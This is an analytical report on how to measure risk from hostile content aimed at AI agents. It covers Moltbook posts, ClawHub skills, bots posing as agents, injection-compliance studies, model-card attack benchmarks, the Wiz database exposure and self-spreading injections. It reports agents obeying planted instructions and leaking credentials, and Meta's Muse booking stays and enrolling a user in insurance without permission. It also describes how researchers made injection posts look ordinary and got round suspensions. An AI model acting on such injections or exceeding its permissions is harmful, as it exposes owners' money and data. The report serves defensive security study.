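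A single operation can greatly change the measured share of malicious agent visits. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent, according to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026). Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, and every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. That week, Cequence counted about two-thirds as many genuine agent visits across five industries. Anyone who trusted the names and added the two counts together would conclude that 60% of agent visits were attacks, even though one operation against one site produced all the attacks.

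The count can also miss genuine agents. In September, a telecoms company began receiving automated visits that appeared to come from an ordinary desktop browser. They grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The program signed in, passed the second security check, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. It became noticeable after a browser update. The company's customers took about two weeks to switch to the new version, but the program's traffic went from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, as would happen if one operator had updated many machines at once. Cequence rated more than 270,000 of the program's transactions as automated but not malicious. Cloudflare, which also sells bot management, reported that Perplexity had crawled sites under a user-agent string that didn't name Perplexity.

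Counts of "agent traffic" miss some agents and include impostors, so the hostile share can be wrong in both its numerator and its denominator. Cequence tries to avoid this by judging visitors by what they do. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits from mid-October, 85% only read pages or compared products, and about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account.

That share has been rising. Among agents that Cequence tracked throughout the study, the proportion of visits that took such an action rose ninefold, from 1.4% in May to 13% in November. The number of those visits rose to 3.4 times its earlier level, and the rest of the increase came from a 73% fall in visits that only read pages.

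Cequence and DataDome both sell protection against bots, and alarming figures help them sell it. Their data also come from the sites they monitor, which may attract more attacks than most. Cequence's warning about self-reported names makes its figures more credible, as does its finding that most genuine agents were harmless, but outsiders can't check how it decided which visits were genuine.

A site can check some visitors' names against published addresses. OpenAI and Anthropic list the internet addresses that several of their crawlers use, so a request sent under GPTBot's name from any other address is fake. But Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that requests Anthropic's Claude Code sends from a user's own computer can't be verified by address, and it gives no confirmed official addresses for Google's Gemini Deep Research. An OpenClaw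 agent running on its owner's laptop can't be verified this way either. Kaplan (2026), in *Are You Ready for AI Shopping Bots?*, recommends Web Bot Auth, in which an agent adds a cryptographic signature to each request. A site can then check who is vouching for the agent wherever the request comes from, though an agent with a valid signature may still have been given dishonest instructions.

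## From reading to acting: what agents do with hostile content

The shares of hostile posts, skills and web pages measure only the first of the four stages between a hostile item and a loss. The next two stages, exposure and compliance, are hard for outsiders to measure on a live platform. Only the platform's operator can see who fetched a post, and only an agent's owner can see what the agent did next.

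### The Zenity field test

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* provides partial evidence on whether agents act on what they read. Researchers at the security company published posts on Moltbook with a link to their own website, which logged each visitor's internet address and was otherwise harmless. In less than a week, the site received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States had the most addresses, with 468, followed by Germany with 72.

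Agents found the posts on their scheduled visits to the forum, known as heartbeats. By then the recommended interval had dropped from four hours to 30 minutes. The file that an agent downloads each time suggests checking private messages at every heartbeat, looking at the feed every few hours and posting when there is something to share. It also gives commands for fetching the 15 newest posts from the agent's own boards, the 15 newest from the whole site, and the top ten from "Hot", a list of popular posts. Zenity Labs assumes that agents run these commands at every heartbeat, but an agent that follows the suggestions literally would run them less often.

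Whether the agent then sees a particular post depends on what else is in the feed. New agents start subscribed to the largest boards, and during the test spammers were posting about cryptocurrency on the general board every few seconds. Zenity Labs estimates in one place that an ordinary post stayed among the newest 15 for less than a minute, and in another that it stayed visible for five to ten minutes. An agent that checks the feed every 30 minutes has about a 1 in 30 chance of seeing a post that is visible for one minute, and a 1 in 3 chance if it is visible for ten. Checking every four hours lowers those chances to 1 in 240 and 1 in 24. The spam therefore hid other people's hostile posts along with the harmless ones, and agents that checked the newest posts would have received mostly spam.

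"Hot" had the opposite problem, with some posts staying near the top for more than 17 days when its ranking should have pushed them out. An agent that fetched the list every 30 minutes would have received the same post over 800 times in that period, though a count of posts would include it only once. A new post would have needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to get onto the list. The same agents kept coming back to the top posts, which helps explain why those posts had between 43,000 and 113,000 comments. Comment counts are therefore a poor guide to how many different agents have read a post.

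The researchers wrote their first post by hand in the style of a prompt injection. It attracted five upvotes, several comments and the first visits to their site, but a reworded version got no upvotes or comments. To separate the effect of wording from that of timing, they copied a page of Moltbook's newest posts to their own server, replaced one post with their own, and had test agents read the copy. The agents ran on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus. They mostly ignored simple prompt injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. Posts in languages other than English also did worse.

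The researchers, whom The Decoder names as Stav Cohen and Joao Donato, built the campaign around an invented plan to connect agents in a "mesh". The posts that worked looked like ordinary contributions. Some told a story, such as one that began "I audited the Agent Mesh". Others ended with an open question or discussed heartbeats and skills, which already appear in an agent's own instructions. The researchers varied the persona and tone from post to post because Moltbook suspends accounts that repeat themselves. They also ran several accounts, which let them get around the limit of one post per half hour and upvote their own posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers' accounts. Some agents republished versions of the posts.

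A phrase search like those used on the open web would therefore find the crude attacks that agents in the test mostly ignored, but would probably miss the posts that brought agents to the researchers' site.

The field test measured how many agents would open a link, which doesn't show that anyone could have taken over a thousand of them. Opening links is a normal part of an agent's work, and an agent can read a hostile page and refuse to follow its instructions. Zenity Labs is right that an attacker could have used the same posts to deliver harmful instructions, but the researchers stopped at the link, so they didn't learn how many agents would have obeyed.

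Addresses also don't correspond one-to-one with agents. Several agents in an office or data centre can share an address, and an agent on a laptop can get a new one each time its owner changes networks. People can read Moltbook too, and the researchers don't explain how they distinguished agents from humans or web crawlers. They call their count a lower bound on the number of active agents. This is reasonable because the count misses agents that never saw the posts, but any human visitors counted as agents would inflate it.

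The test doesn't give a compliance rate, even for something as harmless as opening a link, because the number of agents that read a post without opening the link is unknown. If each address was one agent, the share that opened it would be half if 2,000 agents read the posts, but only 2% if 50,000 did.

### Counting only the runs in which the agent read the text

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 language models everyday tasks in a simulated world of nine apps, including email, text messages, shopping and payments. In one task, the agent has to change the user's password for the payment app Venmo. An email from a lookalike address asks the agent to confirm the change by replying with the new password. Because the researchers controlled the whole environment, they could record both whether the planted text reached the agent and whether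 the agent took the requested action.

Agents read the injected text in 53.4% of the 33,814 runs where one was planted. They took the requested action in 20.4% of the runs where they read the text, compared with 0.2% of the runs where they didn't. The 0.2% happened by coincidence or mistake, so nearly all of the 20.4% must be a response to the text.

Most of these runs also contained three other planted problems, such as a payment that fails without a clear error message, but these made little difference to how often agents followed injections. Across all runs, agents followed 11.1% of injections planted alone and 10.1% of those planted alongside the other problems.

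A study that doesn't record exposure can only divide failures by the total number of runs. If *e* is the proportion of runs in which the agent reads the text, *c* the compliance rate and *b* the baseline, that figure is

*ec* + (1 − *e*)*b*

For the pooled runs, this gives 0.534 × 0.204 + 0.466 × 0.002, or about 11%, little more than half the true compliance rate. When Lia and Dipta weighted each model equally, the average was 10.2% over all runs and 19.5% over runs in which the model had read the text.

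GLM-5, one of the weaker models in the test, shows where the difference comes from. In every 100 runs, it read the injection about 47 times and followed it about 16 times. Its failure rate is 16% of all runs but 33% of the runs in which it read the injection. The 16% rate counts the other roughly 53 runs as successful resistance, even though GLM-5 never read the injection in them.

The same error can hide differences between models. Qwen3 235B followed the injection in 13% of all runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 14%. Qwen3 read the text in only 40% of runs but followed it in 31% of those, while Gemini read it in 75% and followed it in 19%. On a forum that puts hostile posts directly into an agent's feed, Qwen3 would lose the protection it got from reading the text less often.

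More capable models generally read more of the planted text, probably because they search more thoroughly. Exposure to injections correlated at 0.95 with a model's success on the same tasks without planted problems. Greater exposure didn't always mean more failures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read the injection in 71% of runs and followed it in 0.3% of all runs, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read it in 69% and followed it in 1%.

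The 53.4% figure results from the experiment's design and doesn't measure how often agents on Moltbook read hostile posts. For most tasks, Lia and Dipta added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages first, so that it would come across the planted text. The compliance rate is more useful for other settings, but it also depends on where the text is and what instructions it contains. Injections in text messages made models fail 24.3% of the tasks they could otherwise complete, compared with 3.6% for injections in emails. The app may explain only part of this gap, because the tasks and the injected instructions also differed, and a message that no agent opened would count as harmless.

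Here too, agents were much more likely to obey requests that weren't worded like attacks. In the same Venmo task, an email from Michael, someone close to the user, tells the agent to use a different password because the chosen one is too short. Averaged across the models, agents that read such a request from a real contact obeyed it in 46.2% of runs. Fable 5.1, which almost never followed an injection, obeyed 37% of these requests, and GPT-6 Astra obeyed 20%.

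Some of these cases are debatable. The user had told the agent to do only what the user explicitly asked, but had also said there might be relevant emails that it should read. An assistant could reasonably take Michael's email as a correction, though it should have asked before setting a password someone else had chosen. The result still matters for security because a model can learn to recognise the typical style of a prompt injection without learning to check who is entitled to change its task.

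### Attack tests on the September 2026 models

AI companies publish a system card, a long report on safety tests, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out within two days of each other in September. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the Fable figures here are not for the newest version. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reviews the newer model's card.

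Both September cards include a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that pays people to attack AI agents in public competitions. Gray Swan reports that in one competition, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in three weeks. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent take the harmful action and conceal it from the user. About 3% succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who wrote up the competition, include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as British and American government researchers, so the companies were involved in the test they now cite.

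Gray Swan built the benchmark from about 1,800 attacks that had worked on several models, and it replays them against new ones. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had Astra's safeguards switched on, whereas Anthropic had switched off its defences against prompt injection, so the gap between Fable and Astra may be larger than it looks. Most other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison were between 24% and 53%.

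These percentages also depend on which attacks are in the set. In July, Schneier (2026) reproduced figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that gave an attacker with 15 attempts a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. The September cards give 4.8% and 27.0% for the same models. By then, Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report and changed how it tested Opus 5.

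New models have a further advantage, because the competitors wrote their attacks for older ones. Anthropic acknowledges that models targeted in a competition usually do worse on the benchmark, so it leaves them out of its comparison.

### Why repeated attempts succeed more often

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

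1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 0.6%, the single-attempt figure for the older Claude Fable 5, the formula gives 8.6% for 15 attempts. The reported figure is 6.5%. The formula overestimates because the agent fails repeatedly in some scenarios and resists every attempt in others.

An older result shows more clearly that repeated attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. The chance that at least one attempt had succeeded rose to 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts were independent, it would have reached that level by about the eighth and been nearly 100% long before the 200th.

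On a forum, every agent that reads a hostile post gives the attacker another attempt, so the attacker doesn't have to keep targeting the same agent. If 1,000 agents read the post and each has a 0.1% chance of complying, the attacker can expect one success. Attackers can therefore keep finding victims even if each agent rarely fails its own user.

### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic warns that a fixed list of attacks can create a false sense of security, because a model may resist every attack on the list but fail against a new one. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the same scenarios it later attacks. The tests of Fable 5.1 in a web browser instead used attacks developed against an earlier Claude model. In the table, a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt on it worked.

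| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, defences off | Scenarios broken, defences off | Successful attempts, defences on | Scenarios broken, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
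| Web browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The defences are programs that look for injected instructions in what the model reads and, in the browser test, also block dangerous actions. Against the stronger coding attacker, they cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, which would matter most to an owner who expects an occasional attack. But they protected only two more scenarios out of 40, which would matter to an owner facing someone who can try 200 times.

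Coding also produced the largest difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success in coding tasks, while the stronger version of Shade succeeded on more than half of its individual attempts. The benchmark attacks did better when the agent was operating a computer, with a 4.1% chance of success compared with almost zero for Shade. It is hard to tell from these results which setting is safer in general.

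Anthropic attributes the high coding figures to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 comes with filters that pass requests resembling hacking to Opus 4.8, and under the stronger attack they passed on about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injections in them, but the filters had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have contained attacks that were harder to resist. Deployers get the filters and the fallback model along with Fable 5.1, so 56.87% is the relevant figure for that setting with the injection defences off.

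Anthropic considers Shade to have an unusual advantage over real attackers, who can't normally practise on the exact task and who increase their risk of detection with repeated failures. That seems right for a company's private coding system, but on Moltbook an attacker can learn from public replies and open another account after a suspension, as the Zenity researchers did.

In an internal OpenAI test using the company's own automated attacker, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections per query, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI also used automated attacks to train Astra, so the model may be better prepared for this test than for unfamiliar attacks.

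Another of OpenAI's tests resembles Moltbook more closely. An agent with a browsing task can't reach the internet but can find a simulated message board, where planted messages encourage it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. Because the models found the board almost equally often, the difference comes from what they did afterwards. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's 52% is a poor estimate of how often it would follow such instructions in ordinary use. Astra's result is encouraging, but the agent hadn't been asked to use the board, whereas agents on Moltbook are instructed to read and take part.

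### The same malicious share with different agents

Suppose an agent reads 100 Moltbook posts a day and 1.48% of them are malicious, as in 10a Labs' count. It would read about three malicious posts every two days. It would do what an attacker wanted about twice a week if it complied at a rate of 20.4%, the pooled figure from Lia and Dipta's runs. It would do so about once in 22 months at a rate of 0.1%, which is Fable 5.1's rate for single attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark.

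Neither compliance rate comes from Moltbook posts, and a typical scam there may be easier or harder to resist than the text researchers planted or selected. Still, in this example, replacing 10a Labs' 1.48% with the 7.2% that Zerhoudi and colleagues reported would make compliance about five times as frequent, while using the higher compliance rate instead of the lower would make it about 200 times as frequent.

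## Rare events with large losses: the exposed Moltbook database and other cases

Multiplying the share of posts that are malicious by the rate at which agents obey them estimates the losses from individual agents following hostile posts. It doesn't cover large losses that could happen in other ways. On 31 January 2026, for example, Moltbook's exposed database would have let anyone on the internet take over every account on the platform without publishing a post.

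### The open database

*Hacking Moltbook*, by Gal Nagli of Wiz, describes how Wiz researchers found the flaw while browsing Moltbook as ordinary visitors. Within minutes, they noticed a key to its database in the code the site sends to every browser.

Supabase, the company that hosted Moltbook's database, designed that key to identify a project, so publishing it isn't a mistake in itself. Row-level security, a set of rules about which records a visitor may read or change, protects the data. Moltbook had no such rules in place, so the key gave access to the whole database. Schlicht had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site and had left the programming to AI.

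Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records, including login keys for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Most of the email addresses seem to have come from people who signed up for early access to a product for developers. In some of the conversations, agents sent each other keys to OpenAI accounts, so a fault in Moltbook exposed credentials for an unrelated service.

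An outsider with an agent's login key could post and send messages under its name. 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of the site's agents "to post whatever they want". The outsider would control the agent's Moltbook account but not the agent itself, which still ran on its owner's machine.

The ability to edit other people's posts was more dangerous, because an attacker could have used it to reach those machines. The attacker could have replaced the text of a popular post with a prompt injection while keeping the author's name and the post's votes. Agents would then have fetched the injection on their scheduled visits for as long as the post stayed on the "Hot" list.

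Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC and explained the flaw at 22:06. Moltbook closed the tables with the login keys and owners' details at 23:29, and the private messages at 00:13. At 00:31, Wiz discovered that anyone could still edit posts, and Nagli confirmed it by changing one to a test message. Moltbook blocked editing at 00:44 and closed the last tables at 01:00, just over three hours after Wiz made contact.

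The flaw was fixed quickly, but how long the database was exposed beforehand matters more. Wiz doesn't say, but the site had been public since 28 January, so it could have been up to four days. According to Gizmodo, the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found the exposed keys independently that weekend. If two parties found the flaw within days of the launch, a third could have found it without telling anyone.

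Wiz reports no misuse by anyone else, though it questions the integrity of posts, votes and karma scores from the period. The lack of known misuse is only weak reassurance, because copying a key leaves no trace on the forum. Closing the database didn't cancel any keys that someone had already copied. Moltbook would have had to issue new ones, which may be why owners had to reconnect their agents by hand after the 44-hour shutdown that followed. Moltbook couldn't replace the OpenAI keys, whose owners may never have learned that their agents had shared them.

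Counting harmful posts would not have revealed any of this, because every account would have been at risk even if every post had been friendly. Editing one harmless post to contain an injection would have raised the harmful share in Jiang and colleagues' data by about 0.002 percentage points. If the attacker had restored the original text before the researchers collected it, the share wouldn't have changed. All the posts in that dataset date from before Moltbook blocked editing.

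The exposure also makes an account's name weaker proof of who wrote the early posts. The two spam campaigns of 31 January took place a few hours before the repair, when anyone could have looked up the login keys of the accounts involved. There is no evidence that anyone hijacked those accounts.

The figure of 1.5 million keys overstates the potential loss. A person could register agents in bulk with a simple script, so many of the keys probably belonged to accounts with no working agent. The roughly 17,000 owners were the people at risk, especially those whose agents could read their email or spend their money.

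Nagli told Nolan that Wiz had found the same simple exposure in many other applications built with AI, so errors like this one are not isolated. Calculating how often they occur would require knowing how many applications Wiz checked.

### Leaked keys in a "harmless slopocalypse"

*The Moltbook Files*, a study of the forum's first 12 days, offers the best evidence for staying calm about it. The study concluded that the forum was closer to a "harmless slopocalypse", a flood of low-quality machine-written text, than to a disaster.

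They base their case partly on the forum's mild tone. One program rated the sentiment of 66.6% of posts as neutral, 19.5% as positive and 13.9% as negative. Another identified the main emotion in each of 232,000 posts and found anger in only 63 and fear in 258.

Those results are weak evidence about security, because a scam can be cheerful. One of the January spam campaigns, for example, used friendly greetings. The emotion program may also have missed open hostility. One author in the dataset, with about 5,000 posts, may be Hackerclaw, the account that posted most of the "No more humans" slogans. If so, the program labeled hardly any of those slogans as angry.

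The researchers also found little sign of agents organising themselves. Nearly all comments replied directly to a post, and long exchanges were rare. Half of the posts that drew comments got their first one within about 34 seconds, but agents didn't seem to follow particular authors or build lasting ties. The researchers compare the forum to a collection of blogs.

The researchers' main experiment tested whether Moltbook text could damage future language models, which companies train partly on text from the web. They fine-tuned, or further trained, an existing model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the forum's posts and then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version with one right answer, the model's score fell from 0.366 to 0.187.

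That looks like serious damage until one sees the control. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on an equal number of Reddit posts and got nearly the same drop:

| Amount of fine-tuning | Score after Moltbook posts | Score after Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Low | 0.231 | 0.209 |
| Medium | 0.212 | 0.213 |
| High | 0.187 | 0.214 |

At the highest setting, Reddit posts caused about 85% of the drop that Moltbook posts did, and at the lowest setting they caused a larger drop. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from training on social media posts of any kind. The remaining gap of 0.027 is too small to attribute to AI authorship, because the experiment used only one model and the two sets of posts matched in number but not necessarily in length.

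The researchers also checked whether fine-tuning made the model express harmful attitudes. Another language model scored its answers for alignment, with higher scores meaning better behaviour. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 93. After training on Moltbook posts, it scored 91, 80 and 92.5 at the three settings. After training on Reddit posts, it scored 92.5, 75 and 87. The Moltbook score almost fully recovered at the highest setting, although the paper describes a consistent decline, and the 80 has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. These results don't show that Moltbook posts are worse for a model than Reddit posts.

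In this study, "harmless" mostly means that training on Moltbook does no more damage, on average, than training on other social media. The experiment didn't test what happens to an agent that reads the posts, or to an owner whose agent posts something it shouldn't.

The dataset contains signs of the second problem. Before releasing it, the researchers ran software that masks personal information, and they added detectors for API keys, passwords and seed phrases (lists of words that give whoever has them full control of a cryptocurrency wallet). The detectors found text of all three kinds in public posts. In total, the software masked something in 0.47% of the text fields, or more than 11,000 titles, posts and comments. That total includes names and contact details, and pattern-matching software can't distinguish a working key from an invented example, so the figure doesn't show how many credentials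 were leaked.

An agent can post its owner's working key without being attacked, and the leak is still a serious loss for the owner. 10a Labs' malicious class includes leaks of private data, so such a post could be counted, but it would carry the same weight as a begging message that nobody answered. If the post contains a seed phrase, the first dishonest reader can empty the wallet. The owner can't cancel a seed phrase like a bank card, and deleting the post won't help once somebody has copied it.

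*The Moltbook Files* lists leaked credentials among several tail risks, which are unlikely outcomes that could do great harm. Another is that Moltbook text will enter more training data, because the posts contain 13,352 links back to the forum that web crawlers can follow. A third is that traits of today's agents could pass into later models. The researchers advise companies to treat Moltbook text much like any other unfiltered social media, but to screen it for credentials and links back to the site. That advice is sensible for choosing training data, but an agent's owner also has to consider the rare harmful post, as well as the average one.

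### Hostile content that passes from agent to agent

Hostile content can spread on Moltbook even if agents there rarely hold real conversations, because an agent can pass text on without conversing. In the Zenity field test, some agents republished versions of the researchers' posts.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested how far hostile content could spread between personal assistants that couldn't message each other. The researchers simulated groups of people who each had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants only read and wrote files, such as reports and notes, that their users passed around. The researchers planted one hostile file in each group and counted how many assistants took up the attacker's goal and kept it in memory. The goals ranged from favouring a brand of drink to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice.

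| Model | Assistants affected, groups of 3 to 12 | Assistants affected, groups of 30 | Chance of adopting the goal after reading an affected file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% | 100% |

The groups of 30 started with three hostile files and ran for longer, so their higher figures don't mean that large groups are more vulnerable. In both group sizes, a lack of exposure limited the spread more than resistance did. Assistants that read an affected file usually adopted the goal, but only 18% to 55% of the files that unaffected assistants read contained it.

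Spread of this kind changes how the harm adds up. The usual estimate treats hostile items as separate, so that twice as many posts do twice as much damage and deleting half of them prevents half of it. Suppose instead that each affected agent passes the content to *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, one initial case leads to a total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

affected agents. The total is 2 if *R* is 0.5, and 10 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the number keeps growing until the content runs short of new agents to reach. A modest safeguard that lowers *R* from 1.2 to 0.9 could therefore stop an outbreak, while the same safeguard might make little difference if *R* started at 2.

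In the groups of 30, assistants affected early passed the content to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. *R* fell below 1 only as fewer unaffected assistants remained. The content reached only about one new assistant every two time steps, because it couldn't spread until a user shared a file.

Individual cases differed widely from the averages. Among affected assistants, 53% passed the content to nobody, while the most prolific fifth accounted for 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single file led directly or indirectly to 22 of 30 infections and was still affecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant had written it. Deleting one affected file at random might therefore have prevented nothing or most of the outbreak. Even after an assistant's memory was cleared, the next affected file could bring the content back. A count of public posts would include none of these copies because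 they were in private files.

Hostile content can spread more slowly when agents reword it. *AgentWorm* (2026) tracked such content through chains of up to five agents. When agents passed it on unchanged, it got through more than four steps on average. The average fell to three when each agent restated the content in its own words, which made the instructions vaguer and less commanding. With rewording, each further step had a 74% chance of success, so content that had reached the first agent had about a 30% chance of reaching the fifth. However, no agent removed the content on its own after storing it in its permanent instructions.

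These are laboratory results for poorly protected assistants. Those in *Share-Borne AI Virus* could freely contact outside servers, and nothing screened what they stored in memory. The researchers also tuned the attack to each model. Tuning it for GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four, took 4,002 development runs. They gave up on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs because of the cost, though they don't regard it as immune.

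Evidence about social posts is less alarming. *Share-Borne AI Virus* mentions an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which hostile content in posts did not spread past the first agent. It also cites a September report from OpenAI that, while the company was training its models against attacks, injections emerged that copy themselves into emails, files and chat messages. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools used in that training.

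### Muse and the word "isolated"

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for the general public that can answer email, book appointments and shop. In November, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done that they hadn't wanted (*Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, The Straits Times). By then, people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times. Meta called the cases "isolated incidents".

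Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026) reports that one Meta employee was chatting with the AI agent Muse about fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts to the conversation. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances belonged to someone else. Other employees received messages about childcare they hadn't requested and orders they hadn't placed. Muse offered to help one employee write to the seller of a coffee table. When questioned, it replied that it had included details of a delivery that didn't seem to be the employee's.

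Meta replied that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, details the model had made up, and that it had already dealt with them. A member of the Muse team told colleagues that the hallucinations seemed to be caused by built-in prompts meant to make the agent write to users between sessions. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but doesn't say who confirmed it. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real.

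"Isolated" can mean that the incidents were few or that they were unrelated. Meta's explanation makes the second meaning less likely, since built-in prompts could affect many users in the same way. The fault may also have been hard to fix. In late September, a member of the same team said a similar complaint came from a temporary glitch that Meta had fixed within the day, but the post about the bank balances dates from November.

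Some of the other incidents were real. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to test whether Muse could read such messages. It could on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, using permissions from its initial setup, but an iPhone blocked it. The testers had asked Muse to read the messages, so the test doesn't show how often it does so unprompted. But the access relies on a standard permission, so it isn't limited to one employee's phone. Meta replied that users must grant the permission themselves, and Apple restricted this way of reading messages on its computers that same week.

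A few employees reported losing money. According to Infobae, Muse mistakenly enrolled one in pet insurance at $888 a month instead of $200 and booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay for another without permission.

Dividing the 24 reports by the 10 million downloads would understate how often users report problems, because the reports came from Meta's employees and the downloads mostly from everyone else. That division gives 2.4 reports per million downloads. If 20,000 employees had tried Muse, a number invented for illustration, the rate would be 1,200 per million employees, 500 times as high. Even that rate wouldn't apply to the public because, as Meta told Ma, employees use different versions of Muse.

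The numerator is also unreliable, because Reuters reviewed some internal posts, not a complete log of incidents, and one post can describe several incidents or repeat a colleague's. Employees who saw nothing odd had no reason to post, which would make Muse look worse than it is, though unnoticed incidents would have the opposite effect. If the bank balances were real, their owner probably doesn't know that Muse showed them to a stranger. The reports also don't include how often each person used Muse, so no one can calculate a rate per conversation or per purchase from them either.

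For the most serious complaint, a single confirmed case would matter more than a rate. If Muse made up the two balances, it alarmed one employee but exposed nobody's data. If they came from another customer's account, the barrier between accounts failed at least once, and the same fault might put millions of other users at risk. Meta runs each user's agent on its own cloud servers, so it can probably check whether the two balances appear in anyone else's data.

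## What the cases share, and when a proportion measures safety

The Muse reports have no usable denominator. Most of the other cases have one, but those cases differ in what was counted and in which stage they describe between the appearance of a hostile item and a loss.

| Source | Denominator | What counts | Share | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Agents Talk* | Moltbook posts, first 17 days | Anything not benign | 18.28% | Item exists |
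| *When Agents Talk* | The same posts | Malicious | 1.48% | Item exists |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Moltbook posts and comments to 9 March | Malicious | 7.2% | Item exists |
| Koi | ClawHub skills, 1 February | Malicious | 11.9% | Item exists |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub skills, March | Flagged by the registry's scanners | 46.8% | Item exists |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub skills, 31 May | Malicious, by automated verdict | 0.3% | Item exists |
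| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web pages | Contains a prompt injection | 0.0008% | Item exists |
| Cequence | Visits under the name of Perplexity's agents | Probing for secrets or control panels | 63% | Hostile visit takes place |
| Lia and Dipta | Test runs with a planted injection | Agent read the text | 53.4% | Exposure |
| Lia and Dipta | Runs in which the agent read the text | Agent took the requested action | 20.4% | Compliance |
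| Khodayari and colleagues | Summaries of injected pages, as plain text | Model followed the injection | 3.9% | Compliance |
| Anthropic | Single benchmark attacks on Fable 5.1 | Attack succeeded | 0.1% | Compliance |
| Wiz | Moltbook accounts on 31 January | Open to takeover | 100% | Loss possible with no hostile item |

No row gives the proportion of agents or owners who lost anything. Even the Wiz figure describes what an outsider could have done, and nobody knows whether anyone did it.

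A few actors produced much of what the researchers counted on the forum, in the registry and on the web. Two accounts wrote up to one in six of the harmful posts in 10a Labs' data. Without one campaign, Koi's figure for the registry would have been 0.24% instead of 11.9%. On the web, two hosts held 1,463 pages with an instruction to tell a story, an eighth of all the injected pages Khodayari and colleagues found. Ordinary posting is uneven too. *The Moltbook Files* counted 34,905 authors, most of whom wrote fewer than ten posts, while a few wrote thousands.

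The share of hostile posts is less stable than the size of the dataset suggests, because one person with a script can move it by several points in an afternoon. A sample of 228,684 posts would give a very precise percentage if 228,684 people had each decided separately whether to post something hostile. Since they didn't, the share for one month is a poor forecast of the next.

The choice of definition affects the results at least as much. The three ClawHub figures in the table come from the same registry within four months, yet the highest is more than 150 times the lowest. This is mainly because "flagged by a scanner" and "malicious" are very different tests. On Moltbook, the reviewers and the model disagreed most often on the manipulative label, which accounts for most of 10a Labs' headline figure.

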